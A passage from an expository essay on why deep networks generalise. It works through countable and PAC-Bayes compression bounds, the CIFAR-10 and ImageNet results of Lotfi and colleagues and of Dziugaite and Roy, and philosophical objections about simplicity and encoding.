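These examples show that models other than deep networks can fit noise and still learn from structured data, but they do less to explain why deep networks can. The polynomial's preference comes from an explicit penalty, while the original puzzle concerns networks trained without one. Wilson replies that architecture, optimiser and size can all produce soft biases, and that larger networks often end up more compressible, though why they do is still an open question. The Gaussian process reproduces the pattern of the CIFAR-10 results, but such models do not necessarily match a network's accuracy. When Zhang and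 colleagues used a Gaussian kernel on raw pixels, the test error was 46 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for the small Inception. Wilson accepts that learning features from data largely sets neural networks apart.

### A bound that depends on the length of a file

The formal part of Wilson's case begins with the countable-hypothesis bound. Before seeing the data, give every model $h$ a prior weight $P(h)$, so that the weights sum to at most 1. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model satisfies

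$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

If all the models in a finite class have equal weight, $\ln(1/P(h))$ equals $\ln|H|$ and the bound reduces to the finite-class bound. With unequal weights, a model with a large prior weight gets a better guarantee, however many other models there are.

The proof changes one step of the finite-class argument. Allow each model its own gap $t(h)$, chosen so that

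$$e^{-2n\,t(h)^2} = P(h)\,\delta$$

By Hoeffding's inequality, model $h$ exceeds its allowance $t(h)$ with probability at most $P(h)\delta$. These probabilities sum to at most $\delta$ over all models. Solving for $t(h)$ gives the square root in the bound.

The length of a computer file can supply the prior. Fix a file format in advance, and give a model a weight that halves with every extra bit in its description. If the stored model takes $C$ bits, then

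$$\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} \le C\ln 2 + 2\ln C$$

where the last term pays for marking where the file ends. The architecture and the program that loads the file cost nothing, because they don't depend on the training data. Wilson's recipe is to train a network with any optimiser, measure its training error and file size, and put both into the bound.

With 50,000 examples, and ignoring the confidence term, a gap of at most 0.25 requires

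$$\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} \le 2 \times 50{,}000 \times 0.25^2 = 6{,}250$$

which is about 9,000 bits, or 1.1 kilobytes. The small Inception has 1.65 million weights of 32 bits each. To qualify, its file would have to shrink by a factor of nearly 6,000.

No file format can make the bound informative for random labels. As with parameter volume, the weights of all $10^n$ labellings add up to at most 1, so a random labelling has an average weight of at most $10^{-n}$. For a network that fits random labels, $\ln(1/P(h))$ is therefore almost certainly at least about $n\ln 10$. This makes the bound on the gap at least $\sqrt{\ln(10)/2}$, or 107 per cent, for any number of images. The bound therefore meets Zhang and colleagues' test, because it can be small for true labels but must be vacuous for random ones.

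### PAC-Bayes bounds

The countable bound charges for describing one exact model. If many models are equally good, there is no need to specify which one, and the charge can be lower. A PAC-Bayes bound therefore covers a distribution $Q$ over models. In the version that Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, use to introduce the subject,

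$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[\text{true error}] \le \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[\text{training error}] + \sqrt{\frac{\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(n/\delta) + 2}{2n-1}}$$

The prior $P$ must not depend on the training data, but $Q$ may. The divergence $\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is the average of $\ln(Q(h)/P(h))$ over models drawn from $Q$. If $Q$ contains a single model, the divergence is $\ln(1/P(h))$, and the resulting bound is nearly the countable bound. If $Q$ is the prior restricted to the models that fit the training set, the divergence is $\ln(1/P(S))$, where $P(S)$ is the prior probability of those models. Researchers call $Q$ the posterior, but *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (2025) warns against confusing it with the Bayesian posterior.

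Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, made such a bound informative for networks with many more weights than training images. They used Gaussian distributions for both $P$ and $Q$. For a single weight with prior variance $\lambda$, posterior variance $s$ and a distance $d$ between the two means, the divergence is

$$\frac12\left(\frac{s}{\lambda} + \frac{d^2}{\lambda} - 1 + \ln\frac{\lambda}{s}\right)$$

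A weight that can stay anywhere in the prior's range takes no bits to describe. One that must be specified ten times more precisely takes about 1.8 nats, or 2.6 bits, even if its mean does not move. Flat minima therefore take fewer bits to describe, because their weights need less precision.

Dziugaite and Roy trained a network with SGD, then used SGD again to adjust the mean and variance of every weight to minimise their bound on the error, with a smooth loss in place of the error rate. On MNIST, with the ten digits merged into two classes, their bounds were between 16 and 22 per cent for several architectures. A classical bound based on network size is already vacuous on MNIST for a network with 72 units in its first hidden layer. Wilson reports that Dziugaite and Roy's bound was vacuous on MNIST with noisy labels.

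Dziugaite and Roy's error bounds are still loose compared with the bound of about 3 per cent obtained from held-out images. They say they can demonstrate some generalisation but cannot fully explain how much there is.

### Compressing image classifiers

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) gave the first informative bounds for networks of practical size, by compressing trained networks with standard engineering methods. The paper describes its bounds as "far from tight". It estimates that for a sharp bound, a network with 90 per cent training accuracy and 70 per cent test accuracy on ImageNet would have to fit into about 30 kilobytes, a tenth of the size the paper achieved. The countable bound agrees with this estimate. For a 30-kilobyte network, it adds about 26 percentage points to the training error of 10 per cent, giving an upper limit of 36 per cent, compared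 with a test error of 30 per cent.

Lotfi and colleagues compressed networks much further by restricting training from the start. They wrote the weights as

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pw$$

where $\theta_0$ is the random starting point, $P$ here is a fixed random matrix, and $w$ is a list of only $d$ trainable numbers. Since $\theta_0$ and $P$ do not depend on the data, only $w$ needs describing. They rounded its entries to $L$ learned values and gave common values shorter codes. If the code needs $H$ bits per entry on average, the total is at most about

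$$dH + L(16 + \log_2 d) + 2$$

bits. With 3,000 numbers, seven possible values and 2 bits per entry, that is roughly 6,200 bits, however many weights the full network has. They tried several values of $d$ and kept the one that gave the best bound.

These are the resulting upper bounds on the error, in per cent:

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression after training (2018) | 46 | 100 | 96.5 |
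| Random subspace, prior fixed in advance | 11.6 | 58.2 | 93.5 |
| Random subspace, prior trained on part of the data | 1.4 | 16.6 | 40.9 |

Random guessing gives an error of 90 per cent on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 99.9 per cent on ImageNet, so every bound except the 2018 one for CIFAR-10 guarantees a lower error than guessing.

The bounds in the bottom row look the most impressive but explain the least. To get them, Lotfi and colleagues first train a network on some of the images and centre the prior on it, then use the remaining images to compute the bound. They show that testing the first network on those remaining images gives a guarantee about as good. The bound therefore amounts to a held-out test and does not explain why the first network was good. They conclude that priors fixed before any training are more informative. The relevant figure for the argument about simplicity is therefore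 58.2 per cent. Wilson, a co-author of the paper, later cites the 16.6 per cent figure as evidence of how tight these bounds can be, without mentioning the data-dependent prior.

Changes in the fixed-prior bounds are more informative than their absolute size. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the pixels of CIFAR-10 images, which makes convolutional structure useless, the bound got worse. On rotated digits, it improved for a network with built-in rotational symmetry. Pre-training on ImageNet lowered the CIFAR-10 bound to 35.1 per cent. In each case, the bound moved in the direction one would expect the test error to move.

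More recently, García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, derived tighter explicit formulas for the bounds and a way to optimise a bound on the error rate without replacing that rate with a smooth substitute. They describe their CIFAR-10 bounds as the first non-vacuous ones for neural networks, but Lotfi and colleagues had published such bounds three years earlier. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) instead seeks tight bounds based on the quality of a network's internal representations.

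### Which network does the bound describe?

Wilson defends compression bounds by arguing that the compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals. This is doubtful for the CIFAR-10 result. The compressed network takes about 1.2 kilobytes, which adds 26 points to the countable bound, so about 32 of the bound's 58.2 points must come from training errors. This is only an estimate, because Lotfi and colleagues used a slightly tighter formula, but it means that the network misclassifies about a third of its own training images. The networks in the random-label experiment misclassified none. The bound therefore applies to a network that does not interpolate its training data, unlike the networks that raised the puzzle.

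A bound on one network can be extended to another. If $g$ is the compressed network and $h$ the original, then

$$\text{true error}(h) \le \text{true error}(g) + \Pr[h(x) \ne g(x)]$$

because $h$ can be wrong only where $g$ is wrong or the two disagree. Unlabelled images are enough to estimate how often they disagree. In this case, though, an original with no training errors would disagree with the compressed network on about a third of the training images. If they disagreed as often on new images, the bound for the original would be around 90 per cent, no better than guessing.

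Dziugaite and Roy's bound has a similar limitation, as they acknowledge. It covers a network that draws new weights from a distribution for each prediction. An average error of at most 16 per cent means that at most half the networks in the distribution have an error above 32 per cent, but the network SGD originally found could be one of them. Their method also moved the centre of the distribution away from the SGD solution. They therefore proved that some networks near that solution generalise, but left open whether the reason SGD finds such regions is also the reason it generalises.

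Several papers try to provide guarantees for the original network rather than a compressed version. *Compression based bound for non-compressed network* (2019) does this using compressibility, and *Bound to Disagree* (2026) uses surrogate models for which a guarantee is available. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) leaves the trained models unchanged. Wilson adds that the newest bounds for language models with billions of weights don't rely on compressing them. A guarantee for the original network would remove the objection that the bound applies to a different network, but it would explain generalisation only if it relied on something other than held-out performance.

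Interpolation of noisy labels is even harder to explain with these bounds. If 18 per cent of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, spread evenly over the other nine classes, specifying the errors would take about 1.25 bits per image, even if the prior already contained every true label. A sharper bound than the square-root one applies to networks with no training errors, but with this much noise it can't guarantee an error below 58 per cent on labels from the same noisy source. A classifier with a clean error of 14 per cent would have an error of only 29 per cent on those labels. Wilson is right that the theory predicts worse guarantees as noise increases, but it does not explain how little harm the noise does.

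### Simple classes and simple models

Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a philosophical objection to explanations like Wilson's. In classical theory, they argue, simplicity is a property of a class of models, and a theorem links it to a small gap between training and test error. Proponents of the newer explanations use the word for properties of individual models, such as a small norm, smoothness or a short description, and assume that models with these properties generalise. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that supports this step, and argue that the word "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption look like an established principle.

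They consider PAC-Bayes compression bounds as a possible counterexample. They accept that these bounds are non-vacuous and apply to individual models, but point out that the bounds are tight only if the models that fit the data have short descriptions under the chosen prior. On their reading, the link to generalisation therefore "runs through an assumption about the learning problem". Lotfi and colleagues justify the assumption by saying that real datasets are highly structured.

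This reply combines two questions. The first is why a network with a short file and few training errors also does well on new images. The countable bound explains this whatever the source of the data. If photographs had no short classifier, the bound would be large but still true. The second is why a short classifier of photographs exists and why training finds it. The bound does not explain this, but classical theory has the same limit. A class of low capacity guarantees a small gap, but whether it contains a good classifier depends on the problem, as Sterkenburg and colleagues say themselves.

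The theorem's guarantee comes from fixing a short list of models in advance, so it depends on the class of models rather than on the simplicity of any one of them. Fewer than $2^{9001}$ models have descriptions of 9,000 bits or less, and applying the finite-class bound to that set gives the same gap of 0.25. The models in the set need not be simple in any ordinary sense. Suppose someone writes down 1,000 networks with random weights before seeing any data and gives each a prior weight of 1/1,000. The bound then allows each network a gap of less than 1 percentage point, though each would fill megabytes in a normal file. Hardly any such list would contain a network that fits photographs, but the guarantee would hold for one that did.

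Sterkenburg and colleagues also observe that Wilson's theorem is essentially structural risk minimisation, the classical method of accepting a worse fit to get a simpler class. They ask whether it therefore counts as regularisation. The CIFAR-10 result suggests that it does, since Lotfi and colleagues got their best bound from a network that lost about a third of its training accuracy. Old theory therefore covers more than Zhang and colleagues originally suggested, but it still gives no comparable guarantee for the interpolating networks that Wilson wants to explain.

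### Simplicity depends on the encoding

The length of a model's description depends on the encoding. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that for any encoding that gives a model a short description, there is another that gives it a long one, so no model is simple in itself.

Wilson replies by citing the invariance theorem, under which changing the programming language changes the length of the shortest description by at most the length of a compiler between the two languages. A compiler would typically take up a few kilobytes at most, which Wilson calls negligible next to terabyte-sized datasets. But the allowance in the bound depends on the number of examples, not their size in bytes. For CIFAR-10, a gap of 0.25 allows only 1.1 kilobytes, so a compiler of a few kilobytes would exceed the allowance. For ImageNet, the same gap allows about 29 kilobytes, so the choice of language matters less.

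The shuffled-pixel experiment shows how large the effect can be. It shuffles the 1,024 pixels of every image in the same way, so a classifier only has to undo the shuffle before classifying the image. Specifying one arrangement out of $1{,}024!$ takes about 8,800 bits, almost the entire allowance of 9,000. If the encoding already includes the arrangement, specifying it takes no extra bits. A convolutional architecture is an encoding with a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together, and Wilson's bound does not count the architecture towards the description length. Photograph classifiers therefore have short descriptions partly because their designers built in knowledge about photographs.

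This doesn't make the bounds arbitrary. An encoding invented after training could describe the trained network in one bit, but the theorem wouldn't apply because the prior must be chosen before training. Most encodings chosen beforehand would not give a good classifier of photographs a short description, so finding one that does is informative. Practical measures of complexity also agree to some extent. Mingard and colleagues, who found that networks favour simple functions, report similar results with other measures.

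The assumption about the world enters through the encoding. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss three ways to defend such an assumption. The boldest is to claim that the world is simple, which they find hard to believe as a general claim. Another is to argue that people make datasets simple when they collect and organise them. ImageNet may be an example, since its organisers chose the classes and had workers vote on the pictures. The most modest is to defend a separate assumption for each domain. They cite Batterman and Woodward, who argue that photographs have particular statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to exploit. The experiments of Lotfi and colleagues favour this last approach, because they can measure how much a given kind of structure shortens the description of a network that fits the data.

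### Predicting the error instead of bounding it

Simon and colleagues expect a different kind of theory, which they call learning mechanics. It would calculate the course of training from the architecture, the data, the objective and the update rule. They stress accurate predictions of average behaviour over rigorous worst-case bounds. They think the obstacle is complexity rather than lack of access, because experimenters can inspect all four inputs and record every weight and gradient.

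Simon and colleagues regard the appeal to simplicity as probably right but incomplete. They think that an implicit preference for simple functions and the idea of learning as compression both seem to capture something important, but don't explain how the architecture and training process produce the compression, or what makes it succeed or fail. They expect the answers to depend on particular properties of deep learning and natural data. Sterkenburg and colleagues identify the same gap, although Simon and colleagues propose to fill it with measurement and calculation rather than a general principle of simplicity.

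They want the theory to start from first principles, make quantitative predictions that experiments can test, and have explicit limits. One part of the programme, a scaling rule called the maximal update parameterisation, already does some of this. Engineers can use it to adjust a network's settings as it gets wider, so that the best learning rate for a small network is nearly the best for a large one. But the rule doesn't predict test error. A 2026 forum post, *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory*, praises this line of work but says that none of it addresses the puzzle of random labels. The post also calls Zhang and colleagues' results "genuinely damning" for older PAC-Bayes approaches. This claim is too sweeping, because PAC-Bayes bounds do differ between true and random labels.

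By the standard of Simon and colleagues, an explanation of the random-label experiment would let us calculate test error before training, using the network, the training settings and measured statistics of the images. The calculation would give about 14 per cent for the small Inception and about 50 per cent for the perceptrons, and would show how both errors rise as more labels are corrupted. Experiments could show that such a prediction was too high or too low, whereas a bound of 58.2 per cent only rules out higher errors. The calculation would probably need a solvable model of deep, non-linear learning and a theory of natural data, both of which Simon and colleagues list among the open problems.
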